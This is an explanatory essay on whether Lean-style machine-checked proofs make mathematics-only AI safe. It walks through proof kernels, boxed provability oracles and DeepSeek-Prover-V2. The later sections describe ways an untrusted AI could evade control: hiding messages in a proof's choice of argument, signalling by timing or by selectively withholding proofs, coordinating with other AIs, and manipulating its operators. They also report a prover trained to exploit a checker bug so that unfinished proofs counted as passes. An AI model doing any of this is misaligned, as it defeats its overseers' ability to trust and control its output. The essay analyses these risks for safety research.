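# Machine-checked proofs as a safety argument for mathematics-only AI, and what they do not guarantee

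## How a proof checker works and why checked output is thought safe

A machine-checked proof is a mathematical proof written in a formal language exact enough for a computer program to verify every step. People write such proofs in software called a *proof assistant*; well-known ones include Lean, Rocq and Isabelle. For decades humans wrote these proofs slowly, but AI systems now do much of the writing, which has given an older idea from AI safety a practical form. The idea concerns a *mathematics-only system*, whose intended task and output consist only of mathematical statements and proofs. A small, well-understood program sits between this system and its users and lets through only the proofs that pass its checks. Some people argue that this arrangement is safe however capable the system becomes, because only true theorems will get through and true theorems harm nobody.

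Whether that follows depends a great deal on what the small program checks.

### What Lean checks

Leonardo de Moura released Lean in 2013, and mathematicians have since adopted it more widely than any rival, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* recounts. A person or an AI system working in Lean writes a statement and a proof. The *formal statement* is the statement together with every definition it uses. The proof can spell out each step or consist of *tactics*, short commands that tell Lean to find the steps itself, for example by trying induction or simplifying.

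*Elaboration and Compilation*, a chapter of the official Lean Language Reference, describes how Lean translates a proof before checking it. A parser turns the text into a syntax tree. The *elaborator*, a large and complicated program, translates that tree into a much simpler core language and fills in what the author left implicit. Then the *kernel*, a small program, checks whether the translated proof follows the rules of the logic.

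In the core language, a statement is a *type*, and a proof is an expression of that type, roughly as 7 is an expression of type "natural number". For example, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The kernel can therefore check a proof mechanically. It works out the expression's type and compares it with the statement the author declared, unfolding definitions and calculating where necessary. If the two match, it accepts the proof.

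The individual rules are simple. Peano Lab's notes *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* give a few examples from a teaching prover whose entire checker is 234 lines of Python. The checker accepts a proof of "A implies B" only if the rest of the proof establishes B with A added to the assumptions. It accepts a proof by induction only if that proof includes a proof for zero and a proof of the step from each number to the next. None of this calls for judgement, and it makes no difference how plausible the proof sounds.

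Lean's logic is richer than that, but its kernel stays small because the elaborator does so much beforehand. For example, mathematicians often define functions recursively, and a careless recursive definition never terminates. Lean's kernel doesn't test for this. The elaborator has to rewrite recursive definitions in terms of primitive schemes that always terminate, and the kernel checks the rewritten version. Similarly, however a tactic searches for a proof, it must produce a complete one in the core language. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own kernel, therefore counts tactics as code that nobody needs to trust. A bug in a tactic may waste the user's time, but it will not make the kernel accept a bad proof.

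The elaborator translates the statement as well as the proof, though, and no kernel can check whether the translated statement is what the author meant.

### One theorem, and who has to read what

Euclid proved that the primes never run out: for every n there is a prime larger than n. Mathlib, the mathematics library that Lean's users maintain together, contains the theorem. LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Data.Nat.Prime.Infinite*, a page on a search site for the library, shows the statement in one line:

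`theorem exists_infinite_primes (n : ℕ) : ∃ p, n ≤ p ∧ Prime p`

In words, for every natural number n there is a prime p such that n ≤ p. The proof underneath takes fewer than ten lines. It starts from n! + 1, where n! is the product of the numbers from 1 to n, and takes p to be the smallest factor of n! + 1 above 1. Such a factor is always prime. Suppose that p ≤ n. Then p is one of the numbers in the product, so it divides n!. It also divides n! + 1, so it divides their difference, which is 1. No prime divides 1, so p must be greater than n. For n = 5, n! + 1 is 121, and its smallest factor above 1 is 11.

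A reader who trusts the kernel can skip that whole paragraph of reasoning, but not the one-line statement. The statement has n ≤ p where Euclid's theorem, as phrased above, has n < p. Lean has therefore certified a prime *at least as large as* n, which is slightly weaker than both the theorem and what the argument proves, since the argument also rules out p = n. The difference is trivial here, because applying the theorem to n + 1 gives the stronger version, and Mathlib does this a few lines later to show that the primes have no upper bound. But the kernel accepted the line as written, and a human reader had to notice that it was not quite the one wanted.

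Readers also need to check the definition of `Prime`. Mathlib defines it as "irreducible", a notion from general algebra. LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Data.Nat.Prime.Defs* shows a separate theorem connecting this to the school definition, that a number is prime exactly when it is at least 2 and has no divisors except 1 and itself. If someone had defined `Prime` to mean "odd", the kernel would have accepted a proof of a statement that looked identical. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a checklist for people who claim a new result, warns that anyone can give the name `TheRiemannHypothesis` to a complicated statement that is not the Riemann hypothesis. It also notes that Lean allows users to define and name the statement 2 + 2 = 5, but that doing so does not prove it.

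Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, so that people can sketch a long argument and fill it in later. Teaching material from Brown CS 1715, a university course on proof assistants, includes this same theorem about primes with the step "q is prime" left as `sorry`. Lean fills the gap with an *axiom* (a statement accepted without proof) called `sorryAx`, which can be used to prove anything.

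Such a hole can be easy to miss in the editor. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the double tick that marks a proved theorem appears even if an earlier theorem it relies on contains a `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem uses, directly or indirectly. A finished proof in ordinary mathematics should show at most three: `propext`, which makes two statements equal when each implies the other; `Classical.choice`, which picks an element from any non-empty type; and `Quot.sound`, which makes related objects equal once a mathematician has decided to group them together. If the list includes `sorryAx`, the proof is incomplete, and if it includes any other axiom, the theorem is only as trustworthy as that axiom.

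So a person has to read the statement, the definitions it depends on and the list of axioms, which in the example come to a few lines. The kernel checks the proof, and would do so in the same way if it were a million lines long.

### Why checking is easier than finding

Proofs are hard to find even with faster computers, because no algorithm can decide, for every statement, whether it follows from a given set of axioms. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed this in 1936, and Silicon Reckoner's *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)* applies the result to all of contemporary mathematics. A program can try all possible proofs in order of length and will eventually find one if it exists, but otherwise the search may never stop.

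Even where a proof exists, searching for it can take a long time. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, point out that a proof is a string of symbols and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with their length. In an alphabet of 50 symbols there are about 10¹⁷ strings of length ten and about 10³⁴ of length twenty, and real proofs are far longer. Checking a given string takes far less work, because the checker reads through it once and tests each step against the rules. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a verifier for Metamath, another proof assistant, that is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, compares finding a proof to finding a needle in a haystack, which is far harder than recognising the needle.

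*Nonexistence of a Strongly Regular Graph with Parameters (266,45,0,9)* (2026) proves that a certain highly regular network of 266 points cannot exist. Building the project in Lean, including elaboration, took 14 minutes and 44 seconds. An independently written kernel called nanoda then checked the finished proof and all its dependencies, 77,402 declarations in total, in 24 seconds.

Checking a proof can still take a lot of computation. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) settles how many multiplications it takes to multiply two three-by-three matrices in binary arithmetic. Its machine-checked computation used about 478,000 processor-hours, or about 55 years on a single virtual processor. In the main version of the proof, compiled code does the calculations, and Lean accepts the results without a kernel check. That adds the compiler and several other pieces of software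 to the *trusted base*, meaning everything that must work correctly for a checked proof to be trustworthy. In a toy test where the compiled code no longer matched its definition, Lean accepted a proof of a contradiction. Mathlib does not admit proofs of this kind, and the paper supplies a second version in which the kernel evaluates every check.

### Judging a prover that nobody trusts

Checking a proof is much simpler than finding one, so the checker can be a small program that a specialist reads in full. The prover can be anything, including a program that searches at random or uses a neural network nobody understands, because the checker's verdict depends only on the statement and the finished proof. If checking were as hard as finding, the checker would have to be about as powerful as the prover, and people would have as much reason to worry about it.

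This design principle is called the *de Bruijn criterion*, after the mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn. It requires that a small program, open to independent inspection, be enough to check a formal proof. In Peano Lab, a tactic engine proposes proofs and a separate kernel decides whether to accept them. Its notes also describe a failure in a sister project, Lambda Lab, which lacked this separation. The same part of the program built proofs and announced success, and a 2026 audit found that it had announced a finished proof of a formula, Peirce's law, when it had no such proof. The repair was to have separate code check the finished proof before the program could report success.

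It follows that the authorship of a proof need not matter. *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026), a paper in algebra, is unusually explicit about this. It gives the reader an inventory of what to trust:

- Lean's kernel;
- the three standard axioms and four more, two of which stand for results cited from the literature;
- Lean's compiler and interpreter, which run 25 large computations outside the kernel;
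- the formal statement of the main theorem, with its four short definitions.

Nothing else is on the list. The paper adds that the correctness of the formal proof does not depend on how the Lean code was written, and there refers the reader to its statement on the use of AI tools.

Lean's developers are warier of proofs by AI but reach a similar conclusion. The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest attempts at a proof, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to trick the user or compromise the system. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. Rather than rejecting such proofs, it recommends a stricter check for high-risk cases, including "unaligned AI", using a tool called Comparator and a second, independent kernel. The user writes the statement in a trusted setting, and the software confirms that the submitted proof proves that exact statement.

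### The argument in five premises

All of this concerns whether a theorem deserves belief. The safety argument goes on from there to a conclusion about the system that produced the theorem. Written out in full, it runs:

1. People fixed the formal statement in advance, and it means what they take it to mean.
2. The checker accepts only valid proofs.
3. A valid proof cannot mislead.
4. The output is the system's only effect on the world.
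5. A true theorem does no harm.

Therefore the system is safe.

Premise 2 is a claim about a piece of software, while premise 3 is about what validity is worth once the software has established it. An AI system that writes essays can persuade a reader of a falsehood by selecting evidence or appealing to vanity. A proof can't persuade in this way when a kernel reads it instead of a person, because the user learns only that the stated theorem follows from the axioms.

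If all five premises hold, they rule out every way the system could do harm. By premise 4, harm can reach people only through the system's output. Premises 2 and 3 rule out a theorem that is false or does not follow from the axioms. Premise 1 rules out a correct theorem that people mistake for a different one, as they might if `Prime` were carelessly defined. Premise 5 rules out a correct theorem that people understand correctly and somebody can use to do damage.

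Premises 2 and 3 alone support only the conclusion that the output is correct, meaning that the theorem, as formally stated, follows from the axioms. This matters a great deal to mathematicians, and it holds however strange or hostile the prover may be. The conclusion that the system is safe needs all five premises, because it is a claim about the machine and everything it brings about. The two conclusions are easy to confuse when a system only outputs theorems, since "it cannot be wrong" sounds much like "it cannot hurt anyone".

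### Who has argued this way

The boldest version of the argument comes from Harmonic, a company that builds an AI prover called Aristotle. When it announced its first results on its website, Harmonic claimed that models capable of formal mathematical reasoning will produce output guaranteed to be correct, and predicted that they "will be fundamentally safe in ways that the current generation of models are not". Its reason is that anyone can verify the reasoning automatically. This covers only premises 2 and 3. The announcement gives no separate argument for the other three, so the step from correct to safe rests on the company's assertion.

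The same announcement shows that even the guarantee of correctness depends on the set-up. Harmonic tested Aristotle on MiniF2F, a standard collection of competition-style problems. Aristotle solved 83% when external computer algebra software could settle simple subproblems "in a trusted way", and 63% when the whole proof had to be in Lean, which is the only one of the two settings where the kernel checks everything.

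Harmonic's later claims mostly concern correctness. In July 2025 it called Aristotle the only AI model built from the ground up to be "hallucination-free". The Decoder's *AI startup tackles bottleneck where people spend more time checking AI content* reports that Harmonic's chief executive, Tudor Achim, limited the guarantee to the quantitative fields Aristotle supports. By October 2026, Harmonic had extended Aristotle to software and hardware verification, according to the timeline on its site.

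Tegmark and Omohundro start instead from the assumption that very capable AI systems may be hostile, and look for a safeguard that would hold against a hostile system. They argue that no intelligence, however great, can prove a mathematical falsehood, so people can validate a machine's proofs "independent of the alignment status" of the machine, that is, without knowing whether its aims match their own. They would let the AI write the proof but not the proof-checker. This is about the strongest general argument anyone has given for premises 2 and 3. They propose demanding proofs about software and machines before anyone runs them. The safety would come from what those proofs establish, so they want humans to keep control of the *specification*, the formal description of what a system is supposed to do, which is their counterpart to premise 1. They do not claim that a system is safe because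 it produces proofs.

Sarma and Hay (2017) dealt most directly with mathematical systems and are also the most cautious of these writers. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* starts from the idea of an *oracle*, an AI system that only answers questions. An oracle is considered safer because it can affect the world only through its user, which is close to premise 4. The weakness is that the user can be manipulated. Sarma and Hay quote an earlier warning by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg that a sufficiently advanced oracle could work out each person's weak points and persuade people to give it power or freedom.

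They then turn to a more limited kind of oracle, a component that a larger AI system consults only on mathematics. The computer algebra programs of their day were primitive and not very sound examples. In one case Sarma and Hay describe, a program simplifies a fraction before solving an equation and gives x = 1 as the solution, although the original expression is undefined there. In another, a program returns the textbook formula for the integral of xⁿ without noting that it fails at n = −1. Theorem provers do not ignore such exceptions, so Sarma and Hay recommend combining the two kinds of software. They cite the ease of checking a proof as one reason for confidence in formal results.

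Sarma and Hay expect modest benefits from this. They write that flaws in a mathematical oracle are not inherently risky so long as people use it only within mathematics. The flaws become dangerous when the oracle is part of a larger system, which might exploit them to give its user answers that are hard to verify, and so pursue plans the user knows nothing about. A robust oracle has fewer flaws to exploit. Sarma and Hay present it as a complement to control methods such as physical containment, resetting the oracle after every question, and restricting its answers to yes or no. It might lessen the need for the stronger methods, but they do not offer it as a replacement.

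## The Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle: a design that returns one bit

Sarma and Hay list yes-or-no answers among the stronger ways to control an oracle. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made that restriction about as strict as it can be in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*. In this dialogue, Alice keeps proposing safer ways to use a very capable AI, and Bob keeps finding flaws in them. They end up with a *provability oracle*, a system that reports only whether it has proved a theorem people chose beforehand. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, is a standard list of axioms about sets from which mathematicians can build most of mathematics.

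### Alice's restrictions and Bob's objections

Alice starts with an *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions. Bob replies that its safety depends on whether its builders can give it the goal of answering questions and nothing else, and that such a goal is hard to state formally. He adds that the restriction makes an oracle less useful than a *genie*, an AI that carries out tasks in the world and might, for example, protect people from the next dangerous AI. An oracle could match that by writing the code for a genie, but such an oracle would be no easier to build safely than the genie itself. Bob thinks that if an oracle is only slightly safer than a genie, the lost usefulness outweighs the gain in safety.

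Alice stops relying on the AI's goals and tries to contain it. She puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robots and a single radio link to send the answers to Earth. Bob points out that the radio waves depend on currents in the computer's circuits, so the AI might find a way to send more than its answers. Alice then runs the AI inside three nested simulations and tells it nothing about the hardware.

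Yudkowsky left the rest of the dialogue as a rough sketch. Bob objects that the AI can manipulate the person who reads its answers, so Alice decides not to tell it about humans. When Bob says that it may deduce a great deal from its own code, Alice limits the answer to a few bits, each a single yes-or-no choice. Bob then says that the timing of the answer can also carry information, and Alice makes the answer arrive at a fixed time.

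Bob then asks what interesting thing anyone could do with a few bits. Alice suggests asking which of two policies is better for getting the world out of its AI difficulties. Bob asks how she could trust the answer. She assumes that the AI cannot coordinate with future AIs. Bob says that it can, and that if its builders got its goals wrong, any answer might steer the world towards a hostile AI.

In her last design, Alice drops questions whose answers people would have to take on trust. The AI must output ZF proofs of theorems that people chose in advance. The proofs go into a verifier, which outputs 0 or 1, and thermite then destroys it. "I agree that this complete system might actually work," says Bob, but he adds that it is now useless.

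The policy question and the theorem each produce a one-bit answer, but Bob rejects the first design and tentatively accepts the second. The AI can answer the policy question either way, regardless of the truth, whereas it can get a 1 from the verifier only by supplying a valid proof of the theorem, assuming the verifier has no bug. The AI can still withhold a proof that it has.

This is the most careful version of the safety argument for mathematics-only AI. People fix the statement, a program checks the proof, nobody reads the proof, and the sealed chamber is meant to make the verdict the system's only effect on the world. The design supports every premise of the argument except the last, that a true theorem does no harm, because a person can put a code-breaking question in yes-or-no form.

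### The same filter in 2010

Paul Christiano had already described most of this design in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010). He imagines a bottled genie that is far cleverer than all human scientists and wants to destroy civilisation. It can speak to its owner only through a filter. In his first version, the filter passes any message that solves the owner's problem, such as a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Christiano rejects this version because a valid proof might still contain an encoded threat that tricks its reader into giving the genie more influence.

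Christiano's second filter reports only whether the genie succeeded. It accepts messages for, say, ten minutes and always announces the result after exactly ten, so the genie can't signal through its timing. He trusts this filter because one bit allows only two outcomes, so the owner can list everything the genie could do and prepare for it.

His companion post, *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), supplements the filter with a container based on *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer run an encrypted program without decrypting it. Nobody without the secret key could efficiently tell an encrypted AI from an encrypted harmless program, so running the AI would have no effect on the world that any feasible computation could detect. The operators would check its encrypted output and decrypt only what passed. Christiano acknowledged that the known encryption schemes were very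 inefficient and rested on unproved assumptions, and that the key might leak, for example through radiation from the computer that uses it.

That post also separates problems with one correct answer that people can verify from problems with several, where the AI can influence people by choosing which answer to give. When there is only one, the AI can only give it or fail to. A theorem usually has many valid proofs, which is why handing over the proof is much riskier than handing over the verdict.

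### Who could use a verdict

When Bob calls the oracle useless, Alice replies that it could report whether the Riemann hypothesis has a proof in ZF. Bob asks how that would save the world, and Alice says the oracle might take mathematics further than humans could in two hundred years. Bob accepts that some fields would be decades ahead, but he doesn't think his would be. He says researchers at MIRI have almost never known exactly which theorem they wanted without also knowing whether it was provable, and when they have, it lasted seven days at most. If they had owned the oracle from the start, he says, their field would be perhaps a week or a month ahead, because most of the work is in thinking up the theorems.

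Bob's standard of usefulness is demanding. *Boxed AI*, a companion page on Arbital, where the dialogue first appeared, describes the central difficulty as finding a channel that the AI cannot use to manipulate its operators but that still carries information important enough to change the course of events. It gives the provability oracle as an example of a channel that might well be safe, but adds that nobody knows how to save the world with it.

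His reason is also specific to his field. Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, so number theorists no longer have to come up with it. They have proved many results on the assumption that it is true, and a 1 from the oracle would immediately make all of those results theorems.

Even there, a verdict is worth less than it seems. Auslander (2008), in *On the Roles of Proof in Mathematics*, points out that proofs often contain smaller results that are interesting in themselves, which mathematicians would lose if they only catalogued what is true. He quotes John Franks, who asked in 1989 who would be satisfied if God announced that the Riemann hypothesis was true but withheld the proof. A commenter on Christiano's post gives the example of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which made great progress on a deeper problem, the modularity conjecture, that mathematicians proved in full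 a few years later. A box that returned "1" for Fermat's Last Theorem would have given them none of that progress. So Bob may overstate the benefit when he says that some fields would be decades ahead.

A mathematician could recover some of what a one-bit answer leaves out by asking more questions. With a plan for a proof, they could ask the oracle about each intermediate claim and learn which steps hold. But they would have to think up the steps themselves, which is the kind of work Bob says the oracle can't do.

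Engineers often want only the verdict. A chip designer who asks whether any input makes a circuit give the wrong output doesn't care what the proof looks like. A commenter on Arbital's copy of the dialogue calls the provability box equivalent, up to a constant factor, to a good SAT solver, a program that decides whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a list of constraints. Engineers already use SAT solvers to check circuits, and a much stronger one would be valuable.

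Bob's reason therefore applies to young subjects that lack the right definitions, but not where people have already written down what they want to know. His larger complaint still stands, because faster chip verification doesn't stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. However, someone who only wants better mathematics or more reliable hardware doesn't need to meet his standard.

### Recovering a whole proof from yes-or-no answers

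Christiano also wanted proofs as well as verdicts, and he saw that the owner could build a proof from many verdicts. The owner first asks whether the genie can find a proof of length 1, then of length 2, and so on until the filter reports success. Suppose that happens at length 10,000,000. The owner next asks for a proof of that length beginning with 0. If the filter reports failure, the proof must begin with 1, and the owner asks about 10, then 100 or 101 depending on the answer, fixing one symbol at a time. The result is the shortest proof the genie could find, and the first in alphabetical order among those of that length. The genie did not choose this proof, so it should have had no opportunity to hide a message in it.

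This takes about two questions per symbol. Christiano also sketched a faster method that adds random constraints until only about one proof satisfies them all. He estimated that it could extract a trillion-symbol proof in about 80 questions.

Both methods assume the genie finds a proof whenever it can. Christiano put each question to a fresh genie and assumed it cared above all about its own survival. The owner would release it if it produced a proof and destroy it if it did not. But a "no" from the filter means only that it received no valid proof. As commenters pointed out, genies that reason alike could all settle on the same plan, such as withholding every proof except the first one that contains a harmful message. The owner would mistake their silence for honest failure and piece together the proof the genies wanted.

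Christiano at first replied that no genie would sacrifice itself for the others. He later added a note to the post saying that the scheme "doesn't work at all", though he thought the article on encryption had held up well. He changed his mind because of an objection close to the one Bob makes about Alice's policy question, that an AI may coordinate with AIs it never communicates with.

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* (2022), a post on the LessWrong forum, proposes a different way to deal with a "no". A *pivotal act* permanently changes the strategic situation, for example by preventing anyone from building a dangerous AI, and the post discusses ways to perform one using an AI whose aims nobody trusts. It starts from the same box as Alice's, with a checker that outputs one bit and discards the proof, but replaces the ordinary proof with an *interactive proof*.

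An ordinary proof is a finished text that the verifier reads from start to end. In an interactive proof, the verifier asks the prover questions, chosen at random so that the prover can't prepare for them. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes the general arrangement, in which a powerful but untrusted prover exchanges messages with a much weaker verifier. If the statement is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier, and if it is false, the verifier rejects it with high probability whatever the prover does.

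A standard example is deciding whether two networks of points and lines are the same apart from their labels. If they are, a prover can write down which point matches which, and anyone can check it. If they differ, nobody knows a short written proof that works for every such pair, but a verifier can still test the prover's claim. The verifier secretly picks one of the networks at random, shuffles its labels, and asks the prover which one it started from. If the networks differ, a sufficiently powerful prover can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the prover can only guess, because the shuffled copy could equally have come from either. A prover that falsely claims the networks differ has less than a one in a million chance of passing 20 rounds.

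An interactive proof can convince a weak verifier that something does not exist, even when no short written proof of this is available, though there is a small chance of error. The verifier's questions must be random, because conversation adds nothing if the prover can predict them all. A theorem from 1992 shows that interactive proofs cover every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

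This repairs the weak point in Christiano's search. When the operators ask whether a proof shorter than some length exists, the AI now has to demonstrate a "no" as well as a "yes". If it stays silent, the operators don't count that as a "no", and the search stops. The post asks for the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs, so only one answer is acceptable. Its central claim is therefore that the system can output only information that the question had already determined, or nothing.

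But the repair is much harder for the AI, which has to show that no shorter proof exists, whereas Christiano's genie only had to look for one. In the discussion under his post, Christiano expected that a hundred clever people could prove the Riemann hypothesis in a hundred years, but very much doubted that they could prove they had found the shortest proof. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* leaves open how much extra work the protocol would require.

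It also accepts that people would need to state their problems mathematically. It suggests asking for designs of molecular machines, if somebody can write a specification for them, and rates this as possibly feasible. Chen and colleagues explain that the requirement is hard to avoid because the classical results on interactive proofs no longer hold when a computation has to consult something that no formula describes, such as a person's judgement or the contents of the web. They cite a proof by other researchers that no interactive proof can cover all such computations. If the result depends on all of the person's answers being right, the verifier has to check every answer and saves no effort.

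Chen and colleagues find protocols for two special cases. In one, the result stays the same even if a small fraction of the person's answers are wrong, so the verifier can spot-check a few. In the other, the outside source has a simple algebraic structure. One of their example tasks for this kind of help is checking a long legal contract while asking a human expert very few questions. Alice's question about the two policies is still far out of reach, because nobody has written down the computation that would answer it.

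### "Or nothing"

Church and Turing showed that no algorithm can decide provability for every statement, so every version of the oracle has to allow for cases where it gives no answer. A 0 from Alice's verifier may therefore mean that the statement is false, that the axioms do not settle it, that the proof is too hard for the system to find, or that the system has a proof and is withholding it.

The verifier protects people from false proofs, but it has nothing to check when the AI returns no proof. A commenter on Christiano's post noted that an AI that is allowed to fail can communicate "choosable bits".

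Suppose that people submit *n* statements and the system can prove all of them. It can choose which proofs to withhold, which makes 2ⁿ possible patterns of answers, so its choice can carry up to *n* bits. For 20 statements, that is 20 bits, or about a million patterns. If the system can prove only 12 of the 20, it controls only 12 bits, because it can't produce a 1 for the others.

Timing adds more. Suppose that each answer can arrive in any one of 60 minutes or not at all. Each question then has 61 outcomes instead of two, and the total is

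20 × log₂(61) ≈ 119 bits,

enough for about 15 characters of ordinary text. If the operators hold every answer until a fixed time, the total falls back to 20 bits.

A proof that people can read can carry far more than one bit. A one-megabyte proof contains 8 million bits. Its capacity is smaller than that because a valid proof can't be an arbitrary string, but a prover can still encode information by choosing among methods, reordering steps and inserting valid steps that the proof doesn't need.

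If the interactive search succeeds, it also delivers a full-length proof, but the system had only one proof it could deliver. If the operators release nothing until the whole search has finished, the system can choose only between delivering that proof and delivering nothing, so it controls one bit even if the proof is a megabyte long.

A few bits can still matter, depending on how people use them. Suppose a laboratory has three possible designs for its next AI system, each of which needs a different lemma. It submits all three lemmas and builds the design whose lemma gets a 1. A system that can prove all three can choose the design by proving one lemma and withholding proofs of the other two, even though every verdict the laboratory receives is correct.

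*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* calls this kind of withholding a potentially fatal obstacle to its own proposal. It describes an AI that holds back answers so that people ask different questions and gradually adopt a plan that suits the AI. One remedy is to replace or modify any AI that seems to be holding back, and to give different AIs problems of different difficulty to see which fail when they shouldn't. This works only to the extent that people can judge how hard a problem is before anyone has solved it.

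The other remedy is for people to commit in advance to a complete plan that specifies which question they will ask after each possible answer. With a handful of questions, they could examine every path through the plan and check that each is acceptable, which extends Christiano's reason for trusting a single bit. With 20 questions, there are about a million paths. The post also concedes that people may be unable to write a plan that still achieves anything important.

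Bob's view that the oracle "might actually work" is therefore most plausible if it is used for a few questions whose consequences people have thought through, and harder to defend if mathematicians consult it every day.

### Verdicts, proofs, theorems and definitions

Most people who want a mathematical AI want more than verdicts. Alice asks whether the oracle could suggest theorems. The table compares four designs using the same illustrative arithmetic.

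| What people receive | What the system chooses | Most that the choice can carry | What people gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A verdict on a theorem they fixed | Whether to supply a proof | 1 bit per question | Knowledge that the theorem holds |
| A full proof of a theorem they fixed | Which valid proof to give | 8 million bits for one megabyte | The method and the intermediate results |
| A theorem that the system picked, in familiar terms | Which true statement to present | About 1,100 bits for 200 symbols from an alphabet of 50, plus the proof | Help with finding what to prove |
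| New definitions, with theorems about them | The concepts themselves | No fixed limit: it grows with the length of the text | New frameworks and designs |

Returning the full proof instead of only the verdict brings back Christiano's worry about hidden messages. Operators could strip out comments and rename variables, which removes the easiest hiding places, but the system could still hide a message in its choice of argument. They could also let only a program read the proof, but then people couldn't study it and learn from it, which is what Auslander values in a proof.

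Bob's objection is to the third and fourth designs. Alice's example is a *tiling agent*, an AI that can build successors without losing its original goals. Bob replies that if the oracle outlines a framework for AI and proves something about it, he is "very worried" that it will smuggle in some decision-theory trick that lets it take over. Even a perfect proof would not reassure him. He says that once the oracle can suggest theorems, it has a rich output channel and many ways to influence how people design future AI systems.

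Yudkowsky doesn't let Alice answer, but she has a good reply. Bob's example is an AI design that people would go on to build, whereas a new theorem about prime numbers wouldn't give them a machine to build. If the theorem is stated in terms that number theorists already use, they can understand exactly what it claims and ignore it if it doesn't interest them. The system would still influence what they work on, as any productive colleague does. So Alice could let the oracle suggest theorems as long as people decide which terms it can use and keep it away from AI design.

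There is also something to be said for new definitions. In the discussion of *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, one commenter imagines an AI writing a textbook on how to build a safe successor, and another asks how confident anyone could be of spotting the best hand-waving ever written. A machine-checked proof leaves no room for hand-waving because it includes every step, and each new definition expands into older ones that people already understand. People could also demand further theorems showing that a definition gives the expected result in familiar cases.

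This works less well for the designs that worry Bob, because the traps he has in mind don't depend on an error in a proof. In one of them, *Pascal's mugging*, an agent follows a sensible-looking rule of weighing each outcome by its probability and value, and a stranger offers it a tiny chance of an astronomically large reward. An agent that follows the rule will do whatever the stranger asks. The rule has a short, clear definition, and a prover could establish many true theorems about it without mentioning the stranger. People would have to think of that case themselves before they could ask for a theorem about it.

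## DeepSeek-Prover-V2: a prover trained against its checker

Alice's last design depends on a verifier without bugs. In 2025 Lean users saw what can happen when a real prover is used with a buggy one. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2 at the end of April that year, in versions with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). DeepSeek used Lean both to check the prover's finished proofs and to train it, so training pushed the prover towards whatever Lean appeared to accept.

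### Training on Lean's verdicts

Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, split hard theorems into lemmas, as mathematicians do. They gave a formal statement to DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model, which planned a proof in ordinary language and then wrote the plan in Lean as a list of intermediate claims, each with `sorry` in place of its proof. A small prover then tried to prove the claims one at a time, and could assume the earlier claims when proving later ones. If it proved them all, their proofs were combined into a complete proof of the original theorem.

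The intermediate claims also served as extra training problems, easier than the theorems they came from. Training had two main parts. In the first, the current model attempted problems that earlier versions had failed to solve, Lean checked the attempts, and the accepted proofs went into the next round's training data. The second was *reinforcement learning*, in which a model generates many attempts and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. In each round, the model generated 32 candidate proofs for each of 256 theorems. A proof scored 1 if Lean verified it and 0 if not. Early in this stage, the developers also penalised proofs that left out the planned intermediate claims.

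The training method compares each proof's score with the average for all 32 attempts at the same theorem. If 16 pass, the average is 0.5, and each passing proof is 0.5 above it. If only one passes, the average is 1/32, and that proof is 31/32 above it. Training therefore reinforces a technique especially strongly when it succeeds where every other attempt fails.

The results were the best at the time. The large model solved 217 of the 244 test problems (88.9%) in miniF2F, the collection of competition-style problems that Harmonic also used, with up to 8,192 attempts at each. On PutnamBench, which draws on a hard competition for North American undergraduates, it solved 49 of 658 problems with up to 1,024 attempts at each.

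Later systems have surpassed those scores. *Goedel-Prover-V2* reports that a prover about a twentieth of the size solved 86 PutnamBench problems. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports 672 accepted solutions at an average cost of $4.72, using Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model. That is more problems than PutnamBench contained in April 2025.

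### Proofs that never reached the kernel

One of DeepSeek's results looked odd from the start. Without first reasoning in ordinary language, the small model solved 23 PutnamBench problems, while the large one, almost a hundred times its size, solved 16. The small model's 23 included 13 that the large model had not solved in any mode. Ren and colleagues found that the small model's proofs frequently used two items from Mathlib's theory of *cardinal numbers*, which measure the sizes of sets. They described this under the heading of skill discovery and printed two of the proofs in an appendix.

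Jiang (2025, *DeepSeek-Prover V2*) opened a thread about the release on the Lean community's chat server. On 1 May, Wang Jingting pointed out in the thread that both printed proofs relied on a tactic that searches Mathlib for a useful lemma, and that little else in them proved anything. Jason Rute, another participant, noticed that one of the proofs ignored most of the theorem's assumptions. Others ran the two proofs and found them incomplete. They also searched the 439 miniF2F solutions DeepSeek had released and found a third case.

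When this search tactic cannot finish a step, it prints suggestions for a person to try and leaves the step open, much as `sorry` does. Lean normally warns that the proof is unfinished, but DeepSeek was using a version from the previous summer with a fault in its front end, the part that handles a proof before the kernel sees it. In certain combinations, the warning did not appear, and Lean neither recorded the theorem nor passed it to the kernel. Huajian Xin, who had worked on the project before leaving DeepSeek, said that the previous prover's checking software relied on Lean's messages and that V2's probably did too. If so, the software accepted these unfinished proofs because Lean gave no warning.

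The proofs never reached the kernel, so this was not a *soundness bug*, a fault that lets a checker accept a proof of something false.

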